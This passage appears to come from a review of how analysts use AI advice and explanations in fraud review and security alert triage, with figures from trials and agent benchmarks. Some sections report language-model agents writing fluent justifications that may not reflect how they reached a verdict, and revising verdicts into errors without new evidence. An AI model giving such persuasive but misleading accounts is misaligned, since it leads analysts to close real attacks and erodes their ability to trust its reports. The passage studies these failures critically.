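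The ratings don't prove that explanations are less useful for honest purchases, because any six features will get a low average if analysts spread their ratings across many. Still, the finding fits analysts' requests after the 2022 experiment. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with the team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been. One wanted all the important information in a single window.

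Martin and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether analysts could work from the score and explanation alone. Without the purchase data, loss barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%), but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. Hiding this data might save time, but nobody has tried it with people, and it would remove the information that analysts use to recognise an honest customer.

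### Newer trials

Newer studies often test explanations written by language models, but few measure whether reviewers make better decisions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found only three with evidence about people or users. One of the three assessed the quality of 500 investigations carried out by software, and another measured how recipients of phishing warnings behaved, so at most one measured reviewers' decisions.

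Money-laundering review is also similar to SOC triage. Analysts face many false positives and must quickly decide whether an alert is benign, needs more investigation or should be reported, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals in this field preferred explanations that traced the path of the money over lists of features. They rated the explanations on qualities such as trust and clarity, but such ratings had little to do with performance in the 2022 fraud experiment.

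In *Tracing the Shadows* (2026), six auditors used a new tool to trace the money stolen in two cryptocurrency thefts. This took them 10 and 3 minutes, compared with about 25 and 8 minutes using only public records. The auditors already knew that a theft had taken place, so the study doesn't show whether the tool helps to clear an innocent transfer.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month in which three analysts used a new system in live work to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% to 89% and the number of alerts from 211 to 302, so unproductive alerts fell from about 82 to 33. The analysts said the system's written explanations reduced their effort, but the system also replaced the old detection rules, and that change could account for the whole improvement.

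The largest recent trial, reported in *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 80% of live requests at the Chinese online retailer JD.com to a language model. The model wrote an analysis of each case, using the company's records of past cases and common innocent explanations. For example, 20 restaurant orders from one internet address may look like coordinated fraud but come from an office building. For the other 20% of requests, reviewers got a standard text based on the features that most influenced the older detection system. The trial therefore compares something close to an event explanation with a score explanation.

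Average review time fell from 15.2 minutes to 3.1, and reviewers accepted 82% of the new analyses, compared with 31% of the old texts. The paper also reports that cases reviewed per day rose from 945 to 4,600. This seems to be the same time saving expressed differently, since total review time works out to about 240 hours a day both before and after the change.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers' final decisions were correct. Reviewers may have accepted more analyses because the analyses were better, or because they were more persuasive. In a separate test without reviewers, the better version of the new system had a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 82% and 4% for the older system. In a queue of 1,000 purchases with 15% fraud, the new system would catch three more frauds and wrongly flag 51 more legitimate purchases. Reviewers would have about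 three minutes per case to catch these errors.

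## When an explanation leads an analyst to the wrong decision

Reviewers at JD.com accepted most of the new system's analyses, but this doesn't show whether they rejected the incorrect ones. To find out, researchers have to count people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid.

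Suppose a system advises analysts to close or escalate each of 100 alerts, and its advice is right for 80 of them. The analysts first see the advice alone, then similar advice with an explanation.

| | Advice alone: followed | Advice alone: rejected | With explanation: followed | With explanation: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 64 | 16 | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong advice (20) | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

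The analysts make 80 correct decisions either way (64 + 16 and 72 + 8), but with the explanation they follow wrong advice three times as often. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would show no effect from the explanation.

### Why a reason to close is more dangerous

A persuasive explanation for closing an alert saves an analyst perhaps ten minutes if the alert is harmless. If the alert is a real attack, the analyst closes it and probably nobody looks at it again. A persuasive explanation for escalating a harmless alert does less damage, because the Tier 2 analyst who receives it will usually discover the mistake.

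Suppose the advice in the table was always to close the alert, so the 20 cases where it was wrong were attacks. The explanation leads analysts to close eight more harmless alerts, which saves $80 at $10 a check. They also close eight more attacks, which costs $80,000 at $10,000 each. Real queues contain far fewer attacks, but closing an alert unchecked still saves money on average only if the chance that it is an attack is below one in 1,000.

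An accurate explanation can do the same harm, as a note about the 3CX app's valid signature would have.

Practitioners seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of language models in SOCs, they ranked overreliance as a greater concern than invented facts and worried more about missed attacks than false positives. This is in some tension with Rastogi and colleagues' finding that analysts would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant.

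### When the AI is no better than the person

Explanations tend to look good in experiments where the AI is much more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to follow such a system will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can spot its mistakes.

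In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They learned after each answer whether they had been right, and on the reviews they earned a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy, so they had good reason not to copy it.

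On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they were right 88% of the time, and the one-point drop could easily be chance.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the answer was right and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Better explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. For the law school questions, these were short supporting arguments that one of the researchers wrote for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For the reviews, they were highlights chosen by a person.

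The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the AI less. SOC analysts can't count on mistakes being obvious or on getting feedback.

### Making people think first

Checking every explanation is tiring, so people may decide once whether the system is generally competent, stop checking, and then follow its advice even when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting this habit, in several forms. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which of about ten ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

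Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. The others decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
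| Followed the AI's wrong choice | — | 64% | 48% |

In the first row, the forcing steps seem to have done almost nothing, while in the other two they substantially reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse than people who saw its advice at once. Working back from the table, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72%.

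The experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanations, because nobody saw advice without an explanation. It also found no significant differences among the three forcing steps, so deciding first may work no better than waiting. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so analysts' preferences may be a poor guide for a SOC manager choosing a tool.

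Wrong AI advice can lead experts to abandon a correct answer, even when they decide before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among assessments in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't change how often experts switched to a wrong answer, but it made the resulting errors larger.

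If a proper triage decision takes ten minutes, an analyst who must make one before seeing the advice saves no time. A 30-second wait on each of the example network's 1,010 daily alerts would add up to 8.4 hours a day, or about $505 in wages, unless analysts spent the wait reading the logs. A SOC could limit the requirement to decide first to its most important machines, where a missed attack would do the most damage.

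### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without a forcing step. It observes that tasks and explanations both vary in how much effort they take. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it is nearly as hard as doing the task. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

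This favours some event explanations over most score explanations. If the advice is to close an alert because of an approved change request, and the explanation links to the request, an analyst can open it and compare the machine, date and program with those in the alert in under a minute. With a SHAP chart, she would still have to find out who started the process and why.

At one minute each, the checks would take 17 hours a day on the example network, but they would replace longer searches for the same records. Analysts may see a link and wrongly assume that somebody has checked it.

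### Hundreds of experiments combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

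Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and read new experiments on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

The update also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This does not necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to see an explanation or not, because the update compares separate experiments in which the AI, the task and the participants also differed. Also, if the AI is better than the people, an explanation that makes them follow it more will increase the gain even if they also follow more of its mistakes.

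A SOC can't tell from any of this whether its analysts accept wrong verdicts, because a negative *g* could come from overreliance, underreliance or both, as in the table of 100 alerts.

### Phishing emails that the AI called harmless

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("An AI investigator in the monitoring centre"; Antipov, 2026) reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The figure closely matches the results of a Microsoft trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

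Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The first group, of 52, worked without the agent on emails in random order. The second, of 56, saw the agent's verdicts and could open its written explanations, with the emails it called malicious placed first. The third, of 59, got the emails in the agent's order but was not told about the agent.

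Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. Correctly identifying an attack earned four times as many points as correctly clearing a harmless email. The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These figures were accurate for the 25 emails.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. To simulate a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and replaced its explanation with one that suited a harmless email of the same type. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst saw one such email.

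| Email | Number per analyst | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent said malicious | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, agent said not malicious | 19 | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, agent said malicious | 1 | 48% | 54% |
| Attack, agent said not malicious | 1 | 17% | 46% |

The last row, with a ratio of 2.7, matches Antipov's claim. It corresponds to about 26 of 56 analysts with the agent and 9 of 52 without. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with one email per analyst, the true increase could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points.

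The claim is misleading about the trial as a whole. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of emails in each row, rose from about 68% to 83%. Analysts missed an average of 0.89 of their five attacks without the agent and 0.94 with it, which is practically the same. The agent helped them catch the attacks it had detected but led them to miss the one it hadn't. If it had made more mistakes, it would have caused them to miss more attacks than it helped them catch.

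### What caused the extra misses

The order of the emails seriously complicates the interpretation. Analysts with the agent first saw four real attacks and one false alarm, then 20 emails of which 19 were harmless. Someone who has just read a dozen harmless emails might well miss the next attack even without a wrong verdict. A comparison with the group that saw the same order without verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of errors compares only the other two groups.

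The trial also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation, because no group saw one without the other. The verdict appeared on the main screen and the explanation was in a separate text file. In Smith and colleagues' spam experiment, explanations did seem to add to the misses, but they didn't fit the wrong verdicts. Bono's explanations did fit, which makes his test more realistic in that respect. However, the agent had recognised these attacks before Bono changed its answers, which makes the test less realistic. Attacks that fool a real agent are probably harder for people too, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them.

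A better trial would show every analyst the verdict and a random half of them the explanation as well. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggests testing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with different combinations of reasoning, sources and confidence.

Bono concludes that analysts don't simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts, and the figures support this. Analysts with the agent spent longer on malicious emails (about 2.8 minutes each, compared with 1.9 without it) and less time on harmless ones (1.8 compared with 2.4). The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit its totals only as minutes. The time for the whole queue did not differ significantly (about 51 minutes with the agent, compared with 57 without it).

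*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports similar evidence from a working SOC. Analysts and an AI companion reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and in all seven the analyst closed as benign a ticket the AI had called malicious. No analyst changed a benign verdict to malicious. The AI's benign verdicts may all have been right, or analysts may not have looked closely enough to find a wrong one.

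### Whether to skip the emails the AI clears

When the agent classifies an email as harmless, Microsoft's product closes it without showing it to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts usually agree with the agent and reviewing those emails takes time. Analysts who see a verdict are a poor safeguard against its mistakes, but they still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had classified as harmless, while automatic closing catches none.

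In the trial, checking the 20 emails that the agent had called harmless took about 36 minutes, or $36, and caught about half an attack on average. This is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about $67. The agent may do better in live use, but even if only one in 1,000 of the emails it clears is an attack, the check is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about $3,300, which is still less than the $10,000 in the earlier examples. Hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has decided might make the check more valuable, since analysts without the agent missed only 17% of these attacks.

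### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence figures are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so about 5% of the alerts it gives a 5% chance of being attacks should be attacks. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did well when they saw the AI's answer with calibrated confidence, but no group saw the answer without the confidence figure, so the benefit may have come from the answer alone.

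Bono's analysts knew how often the agent was right and still accepted nearly half of its wrong "not malicious" verdicts. They couldn't tell from the accuracy rate alone whether a verdict was worth checking. A "not malicious" verdict that is right 95% of the time leaves a 5% chance of an attack, and by the cost threshold, a two-minute check is worth making when that chance is above about 0.02%.

A trustworthy number takes far longer to produce than the second or two it takes to read. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 alerts in some category are attacks, a SOC would have to investigate about 3,000 of them and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, and the SOC would have to repeat some of it when the network or the attackers changed.

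### Signals that take account of costs

A tool could instead recommend escalation whenever the calibrated probability exceeds the cost threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested this on a public dataset of network traffic. It assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%.

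| Model and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, cost-aware rule | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, escalate at 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, cost-aware rule | 77 | 18,007 |

The reductions in missed attacks are very large, but the trial involved no human analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe three screens an analyst might see and simulate the analyst's response to each with a fixed rule. One simulated analyst escalates everything at or above 50%, another requires 70%, and the third, who has the new screen, always follows its recommendation. A study with 40 people is planned but has not yet been run.

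The result therefore shows only the usual effect of lowering a threshold. The new screen also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if they fall below the threshold. This rule has no effect when the threshold is 9.1%, because all of those alerts are already above it.

If each extra false alarm takes ten minutes, the new rule adds about 1,240 hours of work with the first model and 1,000 with the second. The extra work would be well worth it in a dataset with tens of thousands of attacks, but in a queue where 99% of alerts are harmless, the same rule would recover far fewer attacks per hour. Analysts may also start to ignore recommended escalations if they learn that most are false alarms, and a simulation that assumes analysts follow every recommendation can't show this effect.

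### Evidence on both sides, without a verdict

A tool could keep an analyst from following a wrong verdict by not showing her one. It would list the evidence that an alert is an attack next to the evidence that it's harmless, and let her decide. ContextBuddy's dashboard worked roughly like this, but every participant in Singh and colleagues' trial used it, so the trial can't show whether leaving out the verdict helped.

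Bansal and colleagues tested half of the idea by showing some participants the AI's answer with evidence for the two leading answers. In a pilot study this seemed to reduce overreliance, but in the main experiment these participants were no more accurate than those who saw evidence for one answer. Another design showed evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was more likely to be wrong, but a person who doubts the AI's answer still has to work out the right one, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

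*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found much the same from hiding the AI's answers. People who saw a model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Another group, who worked on parts of each problem without seeing the model's answers, showed less sign of overreliance. But they scored 25 percentage points lower on the problems the model got right and did not score significantly better on the ones it got wrong.

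Triage is easier, because an analyst who doubts that an alert is harmless can escalate it without knowing exactly what happened. But if reading a second list takes 30 seconds per alert, the example SOC would again spend about 8.4 hours a day on it. It would also lose whatever time analysts had saved by accepting correct verdicts quickly.

### A second look at closed alerts

Organisations often add human review to catch an AI's mistakes, but the results depend on which alerts the human reviews. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks and reviews alerts raised by an automated system. When the analyst can review all the alerts instead of 12% of them, the chance that a harmless event leads to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst can now mistakenly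 dismiss any alert about a real attack.

Reviewing closed alerts has the opposite effect, since the second analyst can only reopen them. Suppose analysts at the example SOC close 1,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack, and the second analyst re-examines 50 of them at random. At ten minutes each, this takes 8.3 hours and costs $500 a day. If she always recognises an attack, she will find one about every 20 days, so the review breaks even if catching an attack saves $10,000.

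The review also measures how often analysts wrongly close attacks, which the SOC otherwise can't know. A year of daily samples would contain about 18 such mistakes. If a new kind of explanation doubled the rate, the next year's sample would contain about 36, which is enough to notice, but rather late. The SOC could find out sooner by inserting attacks itself, as in the Eindhoven trials, although analysts may find these easier than real ones.

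A SOC can find more mistakes by sampling more of the alerts that analysts closed within seconds of seeing a "harmless" verdict, as long as it keeps some random ones for measurement. The second analyst shouldn't see the first analyst's decision or the original explanation until she has made up her own mind, because the reason that misled her colleague may mislead her too.

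## Language models that investigate alerts and explain their verdicts

When analysts triage an alert or review an earlier triage decision, they spend much of the time finding records. An agent built on a language model can do this work. It reads the alert, chooses which logs to search, reads the results and searches again if it needs more. It then gives a verdict and writes a report to justify it.

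### From an alert to a report

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a simple agent of this kind. The test alert concerned a web server and read only "Suspicious behaviour". The agent could search the logs from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it.

1. An ordinary database query counts the events in that half hour and lists the most common types of alert and the most active addresses.
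2. A language model reads these totals and plans the investigation. It picks up to four prepared searches, can write one query of its own, and chooses keywords such as "failure" for a text search.
3. A program runs the plan. It rejects any query that would change data and limits the number of results.
4. A second call to the model summarises the results and states a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. A third call reads only the summary and answers "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asks for more searches. The agent allows one extra round.

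In one run, the searches found 286 failed logins to the user account daryl. The report gave the verdict "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9, cited the failed logins as evidence of password guessing, and recommended resetting daryl's password.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models 100 times each on logs from this attack and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. When the models had only the alert and the totals, none of them called the attack malicious. With the searches, they did so in 81% to 100% of runs. The prompt for the verdict was the same, so the difference came from the gathered records. In the quiet period, the models wrongly answered "malicious" only twice in 400 runs. However, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its quiet runs, so it would not have closed any alerts.

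These percentages measure how consistently the models handled one attack and one quiet half hour, not how often the agent would recognise other attacks. The models also had instructions in the planning prompt to look for repeated login failures.

### How the report differs from a feature attribution

The agent's report describes what happened on the server, which makes it an event explanation. SHAP, by contrast, might show that the number of failed logins added 0.4 to the detector's score. The agent can't provide this kind of information because it has no access to the detector's internals.

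The report can therefore describe activity on the server accurately but be wrong about what triggered the alert. Suppose the detector reacted to a harmless backup while someone was also guessing passwords. The agent would find the password guessing, and an analyst would assume that it had set off the alert. Eilertsen and colleagues would count the agent's verdict as correct, because they treat an alert as true if the logs contain any attack.

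An analyst can easily check the 286 failed logins in the report by running the same search again, but she can't tell from the logs whether those logins led the model to its verdict. The model may have written a sensible justification for a verdict it reached in some other way.

Even a correctly cited record has to be interpreted. The report said daryl's failed logins came from 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to refer to itself, so the record doesn't show where the attacker was. A login page on the server had probably passed the attacker's guesses to another program on the same machine. The report still listed the address as an indicator of compromise, and SOCs often load such indicators into blocklists. Although the verdict was right, blocking that address could have broken the server.

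In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to keep only the reasoning that most affects an alert's classification. For each training alert, a language model writes 10 to 15 steps explaining the classification. Software then measures how strongly the probability of the correct label responds to small changes in each step, and keeps the three to five steps with the most effect for their length. Another model learns to write similarly short explanations before giving its verdict.

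Analysts can read these explanations faster, but the researchers measure the steps only while preparing the training data, not when the finished model writes them for a new alert. The model also receives the alert, so its verdict might not depend on those steps. A more direct test would be to remove a cited record and check whether the verdict changes.

### Why agents dismissed attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), released in October, examines how agents go wrong on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM. The agent started with one alert and had to decide what to search for and when it had seen enough to close or escalate the alert.

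The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, then designed their own, called AIDA. All six used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Method | Attacks dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
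| Self-Consistency | Majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | Separate roles propose, challenge and decide | 7 | 12 |

Of the first five agents, the simplest missed the fewest attacks, but it still dismissed 40% of them. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and did worst.

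Empty searches were one cause of the dismissed attacks. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80% when its searches returned nothing and 27.6% otherwise.

A search can find no further activity because nothing else happened or because the agent searched for the wrong thing. For example, an attacker looking for hidden pages on a website may request thousands of URLs, each only once. If the agent searches for one of those URLs, it finds only the request that caused the alert. To find the other requests, it should search for the attacker's IP address.

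The five agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, counting an alert once for each agent that closed it. Of these, 211 (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all the alerts, so these closed alerts were no less likely to be attacks than alerts picked at random.

Empty searches can't explain most of the errors, though. The five agents missed attacks 602 times in total, and in 391 of those cases they had found at least one record. They also didn't investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

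Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. In 74 of the 95 cases it had found no new records, so the same model had produced arguments for opposite verdicts from the same evidence. This is a good reason not to treat a fluent argument as evidence that a verdict is correct.

### What AIDA changed

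AIDA divides the investigation among four roles. A Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict. An Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches, retries any that fail, and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing. An Adversary looks for mistakes in the proposed verdict, using the records but not the Strategist's private reasoning. A Judge then decides or asks for more evidence. Everything goes into a ledger that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

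Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert on a successful email login by the user rebecca.blake. The Strategist found seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes and proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that this was a scripted attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and the Judge correctly closed the alert.

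An analyst could confirm from the ledger that there were seven logins and no failures. But an intruder with a stolen password could also log in without a failure, and nobody had looked up which program was running at that address. The explanation that settled the case was plausible, but the ledger contained no direct evidence for it.

AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attacks, but the published details suggest that the debate between the Strategist and the Adversary wasn't the reason. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the Strategist would have escalated. The Strategist must therefore have already identified all 218 attacks that AIDA caught.

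The Strategist's prompt probably explains much of this success. In it, the researchers told the model that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, that nobody may look at a closed alert again, and that finding no related events doesn't show an alert is harmless. They also told it that for scanning, the alert itself is often the only evidence. They had adjusted their prompts using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

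A smaller test on 300 alerts supports this reading. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attacks. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the Strategist alone, but used more than five times as much text.

The debate still saves more than it costs. On the 1,247 alerts, it cut false alarms from 43 to 12, which saves $310 if each false alarm costs $10 to check. Running all of AIDA on those alerts cost about $136.

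### Missed attacks and alerts sent to people

AIDA sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. Most of the extra work was necessary, since 84 of the 95 additional alerts were attacks. The other 11 were harmless, and checking them cost $110 at $10 each.

If AIDA kept the same error rates in the earlier example of a SOC with 1,010 alerts a day, it would pass on about 21, nearly half of them real attacks. Five analysts could easily check these, since they could otherwise open 240 alerts a day. AIDA would wrongly close a real attack about once every three days. Compared with a SOC that checks every alert without error, it would save nearly $9,800 a day after its own costs. Those savings would outweigh the losses from missed attacks unless each missed attack cost more than about $32,000.

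The benchmark is much easier than a real alert queue. Two detection rules for errors on the web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so the agents rarely had to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that looked the same. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts, although nobody would know in advance which rules to choose.

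AIDA struggled when they did have to. Three of the seven attacks it missed had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from website scans, but only one of the five from service scanning and an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a SOC would care more about an intruder with administrator rights than about most website scans.

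On a second set of 337 alerts with a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms. It missed the other because it searched for a page address that appeared only once, and all three reasoning roles accepted the result.

The SIEM in these tests also contained no change requests or maintenance schedules. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the Executor access to such records. Without them, AIDA would have no good way to establish that the new backup program described in the first section was benign, however well it reasoned.

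### Benchmark results in 2026

Earlier in the year, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 135 network alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Their benchmark, SIABench, gives the agent a file of network traffic with each alert, so the agent has to analyse the evidence but not find it. The table compares their results with those for AIDA on ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark. The last four rows use the smaller set of 300 alerts.

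| Benchmark | Model | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench, March 2026 | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| SIABench, March 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
| SIABench, March 2026 | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 of 55 | 12 of 80 |
| SIABench, March 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 55 | 34 of 80 |
| ALERT-BENCH with AIDA, October 2026 | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
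| ALERT-BENCH with AIDA, October 2026 | Qwen3.5 9B | 4 of 54 | 1 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH with AIDA, October 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 54 | 31 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH with AIDA, October 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | 13 of 54 | 30 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH with AIDA, October 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B | 21 of 54 | 5 of 246 |

Jajodia and colleagues single out GPT-5, which had the highest accuracy on their alerts. But if a false alarm costs $10 and a missed attack costs $10,000, GPT-5's mistakes would have cost $30,000 and Claude's $10,070. On these alerts, a SOC with these costs would have done better with Claude, despite its lower accuracy. However, Claude missed only two fewer attacks than GPT-5, and because the test included just 55 attacks, Claude's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 10%.

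Model size was a poor predictor of performance. With AIDA, the small Qwen model did about as well as GPT-4.1 on the same 300 alerts and far better than a model 13 times its size. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the table probably understates what current agents can do.

An agent can reach the correct verdict and still get details of the attack wrong. Jajodia and colleagues also asked their agents several questions about each of 25 known attacks, such as which address the attacker used and which file contained the malware. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly in an average case, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. An early failure often led to wrong or missing answers later. For instance, if the agent couldn't extract a malicious PDF from the traffic, it couldn't answer any questions about the PDF's contents.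 Weaker models also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the address that sent the most traffic was the attacker's.

Neither benchmark uses alerts from a working company. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, use such alerts in *CORTEX*. Their system has separate agents for choosing a type of investigation, gathering evidence and writing a report. It labels the alerts it doesn't escalate as benign positives, logic errors, data errors or undetermined, which would help a SOC decide whether to fix a rule or record an exception.

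The CORTEX paper reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% with a single agent that could search to 14.2% with CORTEX, while the typical time per alert rose from 45 seconds to 152 seconds. It isn't clear what this rate measures, because the paper calculates it on alerts that the system wrongly predicted were not actionable, which would normally be called false negatives. The paper also lists recall as a measure but gives no figure for it, so a SOC manager can't tell how many real incidents CORTEX would close.

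### Trials with people

These benchmarks test the agent alone. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 analysts investigated two simulated scenarios with or without a commercial agent called Dropzone AI. Analysts with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

A reduction of this size would cut a ten-minute check to between four and five and a half minutes, a far larger saving than any explanation of a score has produced. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because the 22% gain could be relative or in percentage points. An analyst who is right 60% of the time would improve to 73% in the first case and 82% in the second.

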